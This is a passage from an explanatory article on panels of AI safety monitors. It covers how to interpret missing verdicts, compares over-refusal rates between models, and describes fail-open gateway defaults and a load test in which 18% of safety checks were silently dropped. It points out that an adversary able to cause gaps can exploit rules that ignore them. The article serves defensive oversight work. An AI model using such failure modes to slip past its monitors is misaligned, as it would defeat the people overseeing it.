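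The crude rule of counting gaps as flags is reasonable in some cases. With 10% of items harmful and the example's error rates, it gives the same decisions as the formula if a miss is between 1.4 and 5 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is ten times as bad, the panel should also stop items that three monitors passed, if at least one of the other two flagged them. The panel would then catch 94% of harmful items and stop 9.9% of harmless ones.

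Operators can do a similar calculation when they compare monitors or models. AI in Testing Daily's *Where Live AI Apps Break* (2026) gives vendor-reported figures for two models. Muse Spark Open refused 91.94% of harmful prompts and complied with 78.10% of safe ones, while Beam refused 91.25% and complied with 83.05%. If a tenth of prompts were harmful, choosing Muse Spark Open over Beam would mean about 65 extra refusals of safe prompts for each extra refusal of a harmful one. On these two measures alone, Muse Spark Open is the better choice only if failing to refuse a harmful prompt is more than about 65 times as bad as refusing a safe one.

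Human review adds a third choice. Suppose we assign a loss of 50 to a miss, 10 to a false alarm and 2 to a review, and that the reviewer is always right. If the item with two gaps has a 56% probability of harm, the expected loss is 28 for letting it through, 4.4 for stopping it and 2 for review. At 8%, the figures are 4, 9.2 and 2. Review has the lowest expected loss in both cases, so the operator doesn't have to settle what the gaps mean. This only works if the action can wait and the reviewer doesn't have a backlog from an outage.

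### Outage or refusal?

The probability of harm depends on why verdicts are missing, and the reason can change within minutes. If the 40% outage comes on top of the usual refusals, a monitor's verdict is missing on 62% of harmful items and 46% of harmless ones. Each missing verdict multiplies the odds of harm by about 1.35 instead of 3.8, and the probability for the item with two missing verdicts falls from 56% to 14%. If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, the panel should stop this item on a normal day but let it through during the outage. A live panel therefore needs a way to tell whether an outage is under way.

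Service health records are the obvious place to start, but a provider's status page won't show a fault on the operator's own machines. One example is a November 2026 load test from Project Iris, by Reflection AI and the team behind SGLang. LMSYS's *Announcing SGLang v1.0* (2026) describes SGLang as an open-source framework for running language, multimodal and diffusion models. According to AI in Testing Daily, the server's standard memory cleanup dropped 18.38% of safety checks when 64 people used it at once. With protected memory handling, the server missed no checks over six hours, while producing 59.95 million tokens of output.

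A system with a single fail-open check would have let 18% of its traffic through unchecked under the standard setting. A five-monitor panel that counted gaps as flags would have stopped about 12% of harmless items if the monitors lost checks independently, or 19% if they shared a server and lost them together. The losses might not be random. If memory cleanup mostly hits long conversations, gaps will cluster on topics that produce long conversations, and an operator could mistake a memory problem for the monitors' reluctance to judge those topics. The fix worked in this test, but other traffic could expose other faults, so tianpan.co's advice to run load tests with the safety checks on applies to every new setup.

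Test items with known answers can expose a fault that doesn't appear in the health records. Suppose a monitor normally answers every simple message, such as the "Say OK" that Young and Moody used. If an outage removes 40% of verdicts, the chance that ten test messages all get answers is only 0.6%. The operator would need to send 59 messages for a 95% chance of detecting a fault that removes only 5% of verdicts.

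Simple messages such as "Say OK" can't show whether a monitor refuses harmless items that look dangerous. Artificial Analysis lists a test set that can, XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts containing words often associated with unsafe requests, and 200 unsafe prompts. If a monitor answers "Say OK" but stays silent on many of the safe prompts, it is reacting to wording, and its gaps are weaker evidence of harm than if it went silent only on the unsafe ones. Public prompts may not resemble an agent's actions, though, and a model may have seen them in training. OpenAI tests its monitoring on recorded incidents and simulated attacks and also audits current internal traffic, which should be closer to real use.

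Gap rates by topic, already in the log, are a third source of evidence. In the thousand-item example, 60% of sensitive items and 5% of ordinary ones had no verdict. An outage that also removed 40% of the remaining verdicts would raise those rates to 76% and 43%. A stricter filter might also raise the sensitive rate to 76%, but the ordinary rate would stay near 5%, so a jump on ordinary items suggests an outage. If an outage and a new filter coincide, the operator should expect gaps from both causes and lean towards review.

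### What the software does by default

Many systems already have a rule for failed checks that nobody on the team chose. A live panel that drops unusable answers, as *AbstentionBench* does, uses a majority of respondents. A panel that replaces them with zero, as *ROPOLL* does, comes close to using a fixed denominator if zero means "harmless".

Some newer products make the choice explicit. The gateway software in *AISIX 1.0.0*, which sits between an application and its AI models, has separate failure policies for checks on requests and checks on responses. The two policies can reasonably differ, because stopping a request delays the user, while an agent may already have done hours of work by the time a response check fails.

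The upgrade notes for AISIX advise operators to test both policies with unreadable content before relying on them. They also say the upgrade can repair guardrail entries that earlier versions skipped, which then take effect. An operator could therefore have had a check in the settings for months without it ever running. AI in Testing Daily recommends confirming that an application stops safely when a check times out or returns no score. This is good advice for serious actions, but for harmless, reversible ones, the cost threshold may favour letting the item through and checking it later.

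Whatever the default is, a party able to cause gaps can profit from a rule that ignores them.

### What to record and report

The corrections and checks in use so far all depend on details that an operator can't recover later. For every request to a reviewer, the log should hold:

- the item, its topic, the time and its place in the reviewer's queue
- the reviewer, the model version and the wording of the instruction
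- the outcome: flag, pass, refusal by the model, block by the provider, timeout, other technical error, malformed output or abstention
- the provider's original code and the raw text of any answer
- every attempt, including the failed ones before a successful retry
- the rule that settled the decision

Checks that never ran also need an entry, because otherwise a monitor that the software skipped will look the same as one that nobody assigned to the item.

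Published evaluations increasingly separate a model's refusals from its provider's blocks. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduced an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, distinguishes API refusals from model refusals. For a panel, this distinction helps show which monitors are likely to fail to return verdicts at the same time.

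A published rate should come with the number of verdicts behind it. In the thousand-item example, "The reviewer flagged 9.3% of items" leaves out most of what a reader needs to know. A fuller version is "The reviewer flagged 78 of the 840 items it judged, and gave no verdict on 120 of 200 sensitive items and 40 of 800 ordinary ones." From these counts, a reader can work out the worst-case bounds or adjust for topic without access to the log.

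*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* recommends recording the judge's refusal rate for each item as well as the average score. A judge that refuses to score each item a third of the time has the same overall refusal rate as one that always refuses the same two items out of six, but only the second leaves two items with no scores at all.

Gap rates for each reviewer and topic are more useful than a single total, but they often rest on very few cases. Five monitors and 20 topics make 100 rates. If a monitor gives no verdict on one of ten items, its gap rate is 10%, with a 95% interval from about 0.3% to 45%, so the operator should publish the counts with the percentages. For a live panel, the operator should also publish how many items the rule for gaps decided, which are those where the missing verdicts could have changed the result. In the five-monitor example, that would be about 83 of every 1,000 items,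 including most of the harmful ones.
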